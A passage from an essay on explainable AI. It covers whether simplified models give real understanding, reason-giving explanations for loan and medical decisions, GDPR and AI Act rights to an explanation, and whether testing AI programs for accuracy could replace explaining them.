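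Páez accepts simplified models that are only "true enough" and asks only that they function similarly to the original. One of his examples is a short list of if-then rules for estimating the risk of a stroke, which performed about as well as a more complex type of program. But two equally accurate programs can disagree about individual patients, or agree about them because of different facts. So this example supports using the simple rules instead of the complex program, rather than using them to explain it.

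He also argues that we can't require understanding to be true, because nobody can verify many of the what-if statements it involves. The worry is reasonable for the climate or the economy, but the bank can check such statements about its own program.

Even a completely accurate model of a program may tell us little about the world. Fleisher describes what Sullivan (2022) called link uncertainty, the problem that we often don't know what the parts of a network correspond to in reality. If a dermatologist found that a melanoma program responded to a particular skin texture, she would still need medical evidence to know whether the texture was related to cancer.

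### The feeling of having understood

People rarely check whether an explanation distorts anything important. According to Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, scientists and laypeople take the sense of understanding an explanation gives them as a sign that it is correct. That sign is unreliable, as an example from Strevens shows. Some creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow every step of their account and feel that they understand the canyon, but they don't understand it, because the account is false.

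Strevens distinguishes understanding why something happened, which requires a true explanation, from being able to use a theory, which doesn't. Historians of chemistry can understand the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and use it to explain fires as its supporters did. Similarly, if a bank's letter falsely told an applicant that the bank refuses people with unstable jobs, she could apply that rule consistently to herself and all her friends, and feel quite sure of it.

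An explanation can make people feel that they understand something without improving their understanding much. For example, the confidence of GPT-4's readers rose much faster than their accuracy. This is a good reason not to define a successful explanation by how satisfied people are with it.

### Reasons that justify a decision

So far we have assumed that people want to know how a system works. Martens and colleagues list at least five purposes of AI explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying its individual decisions, revealing errors in its reasoning, improving it, and helping everyone involved learn over the longer term. An accurate mental model helps with several of these, but it does not justify the system's decisions. The applicant can know exactly what the lender's program does with an old default and still ask why the default should count against her.

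Philosophers have long debated how reasons of this sort relate to causes. In the 1950s many thought that giving someone's reasons for an action shows what made it sensible, which is different from naming its cause. Donald Davidson disagreed in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). On his account, a reason for acting consists of something the person wanted and a belief that the action would help bring it about. But someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson argued that the reason a person acted on is the one that caused the action.

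For example, suppose a bank employee refuses a man credit because he dislikes the man's accent. The employee also knows about the man's default, which is sufficient grounds for refusal under the bank's policy, and he mentions only the default in his letter. The default justifies the refusal under the policy but didn't cause it, so on Davidson's view it was not the employee's reason. The man may accept that the bank was entitled to refuse him and never learn about the prejudice.

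A loan program probably doesn't want or believe anything, so we can't apply Davidson's account to it directly. But a fact can still cause a program's output and also count in favour of it. A past default does both if it affects the program's decision and people who have defaulted before are less likely to repay. Neither the surgeon's ink nor the danger of tetracycline to children's teeth did both, since the ink only caused an output and the danger only justified one.

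Kevin Baum and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that people who make decisions with the help of AI often need explanations that give reasons. If a system recommends something and a person makes the final decision, we want to hold that person responsible. But she can't properly take responsibility if she doesn't know what reasons support the recommendation. The problem is clearest when she disagrees with the system.

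A loan officer may want to approve an application that the program recommends refusing. Even if she could predict the recommendation perfectly, that wouldn't help her decide whether she or the program is right. If she learns that the program responded to a default, she can consider whether the default was recent, whether the record is accurate, and whether the applicant was ill at the time. A plausible reason that the program didn't use would be less helpful. It might be a good argument for refusing the loan, but she would be wrong to think that the program's recommendation supported it.

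### Grounds for a complaint

An applicant who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what information the program used about her, as well as how the program works. Suppose she knows the lender's rule but doesn't know that the bank's records include a default by someone with the same name. If her income is 45,000, she will expect an approval, and the refusal will surprise her even though her model of the program is perfect.

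This is close to what EU law requires. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions about them, and a right to contest those decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted the right to information as a means of exercising the right to contest in the Austrian credit case (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, so a letter giving plausible reasons that the program never used would not comply.

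The judges rejected complex formulas and step-by-step accounts because neither is concise and intelligible enough. They suggested stating how far different data would have changed the result, which would probably work well for someone with one fault on her record. For our applicant, it depends on the wording. The bank could truthfully write that neither a higher income nor a clean record would have changed the result on its own, and she might conclude that neither fact mattered. The bank would also have to consider changing both at once.

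A company may object that such information would reveal its trade secrets. The court held that it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by people who rely on an AI system. A person affected by such a decision can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It exists only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

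Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), a law in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its own date may not have moved. But it covers only high-risk systems, so people may find it hard to rely on before December 2027.

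Neither law requires companies to give people a mental model that lets them predict future decisions. An applicant might learn that the bank used somebody else's default, get the record corrected, and never find out what the income limit is. That explanation would do poorly on a simulation test, although it gave her what she needed.

### Whether testing could replace explaining

Some philosophers doubt that explanation should be a general requirement. Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning for algorithms, and that we can solve the problems behind the demand for interpretability without it. Fleisher answers the first argument by defining these words in terms of understanding, but this doesn't affect the second. For instance, a regulator who suspects that a bank discriminates against women can change the sex on thousands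 of applications and count how many decisions change. He would learn far more from this than from the bank's letters explaining its decisions, which could all be true and never mention sex.

Alex John London makes a similar case about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked, because they had evidence that the drugs were effective. London adds that theories about how a treatment works have often been less reliable than careful trials. If a hospital chose a less accurate program because it was easier to explain, some patients would suffer or die. He therefore thinks hospitals should test programs for accuracy and not insist on explanations of their outputs.

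*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications about this question and found no consensus and no trend over time. One reply to London in the review is that drug trial results carry over to new places better than results from tests of AI programs. A program for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during training, but it couldn't grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Others point out that accurate outputs don't automatically make patients healthier, because doctors respond differently to a program's advice than to their own judgement or a colleague's.

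Blackman and Veerapen are not persuaded that explanations would solve the first problem. A doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she can check whether a drug trial included patients of the same age. To do this, she needs to know how the developers built and tested the program. An explanation of one output might sound rational even though the output was wrong. They think there are compelling arguments against letting a program nobody understands make decisions by itself, but they complain that many writers assume such programs are always used that way. In practice, a doctor usually has other evidence as well.

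The example from Thailand supports them, since the hospital could have discovered the bad lighting by testing the program on its own images. Testing is a better way than explanation to find out how often a program is wrong.

Testing is less useful to the person who receives a particular decision. If a program is right about 95% of 1,000 patients, it is wrong about 50 of them, and no patient can tell from the figure whether she is one of the 50. Rueda and colleagues add an objection about fairness. When there are too few livers for everyone who needs a transplant, an accurate program may help save more lives, which they agree matters a great deal. But a patient who doesn't get a liver is entitled to know that the choice was not arbitrary or biased, and they argue that she can't know this if nobody can explain how the program ranked her. London could reply that regular checks for bias would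 protect patients as a group, but those checks wouldn't give a patient a way to point out that the hospital had entered her test results incorrectly.

His argument also depends on being able to find out whether the program was right. A hospital often can, because a biopsy or the course of the disease eventually shows whether a diagnosis was correct. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether those it refused would have repaid, so most of its wrong refusals don't show up in its records. The applicants are often the only people with evidence of such mistakes, and they can't use it unless the bank tells them what its decision relied on.
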